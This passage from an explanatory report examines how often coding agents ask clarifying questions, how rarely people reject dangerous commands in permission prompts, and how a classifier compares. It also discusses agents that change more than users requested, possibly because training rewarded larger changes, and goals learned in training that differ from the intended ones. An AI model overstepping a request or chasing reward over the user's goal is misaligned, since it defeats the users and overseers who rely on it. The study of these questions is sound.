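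Most methods for training models to ask questions use simulated users, so a model could learn to depend on complete answers that real users often don't give.

### How often deployed coding agents ask

Data from real use doesn't depend on simulated users, but it can't show what would have happened if an agent had asked more or less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it.

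New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They apparently moved from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information (21%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

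Independent data is less favorable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped to ask for clarification much less often than Anthropic had reported. The developers in their study all worked on public projects and volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. The two studies may also have counted different kinds of stops as requests for clarification.

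Many developers would welcome more questions from coding agents at certain points. In a November survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction.

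### People who approve almost everything

Asking for permission protects people only if they consider the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

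A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with this classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

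The results still show that the value of deferring depends heavily on the person. In the earlier off-switch example, acting alone was worth 4 points on average and deferring to a perfect judge was worth 8. Deferring to a judge who allowed every good action but stopped only 13.6% of harmful ones would be worth about 4.5.

The falling rejection rate also shows a limitation of simple rules for when to ask. Chow's rule, for example, gives each request a fixed penalty and doesn't account for the possibility that each routine question makes people less likely to answer the next one carefully. An agent that asks fewer questions, mostly about plans rather than single commands, may therefore get better answers and interrupt people less.

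### Gaps in instructions and goals learned in training

The benchmarks leave out information about a task but don't change the agent's training. They can show whether an agent notices that a request lacks a deadline or a file name, but not whether its underlying goal is to satisfy the user or, for example, to pass an automatic check. An agent with either goal would have reason to ask for the deadline.

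AM-Bench's missing constraints come closest to the CoinRun problem, since the agent works competently and nothing appears to be wrong. But agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions included them, so stating them is a simple remedy. It would not have worked on the original CoinRun agent, whose policy had no way to use the information that its designers wanted the coin.

Records of real use can't separate the two problems either. In the November survey, 51% of developers said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested. Some of those agents may have misread an instruction, while others may have learned in training that larger changes earn more reward, in which case a clearer instruction might not have stopped them.

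A more direct test would adapt the one suggested for self-reports, in which researchers train models on examples that fit two goals. They could train a second group on examples that fit only one of those goals, then give both groups the same clear instructions and a tool for asking questions. If the first group asked more often, specifically where the two goals call for different actions, this would be evidence that those models had detected ambiguity in a learned goal. If both groups asked equally often, their questions would probably reflect only what was unclear in the task.
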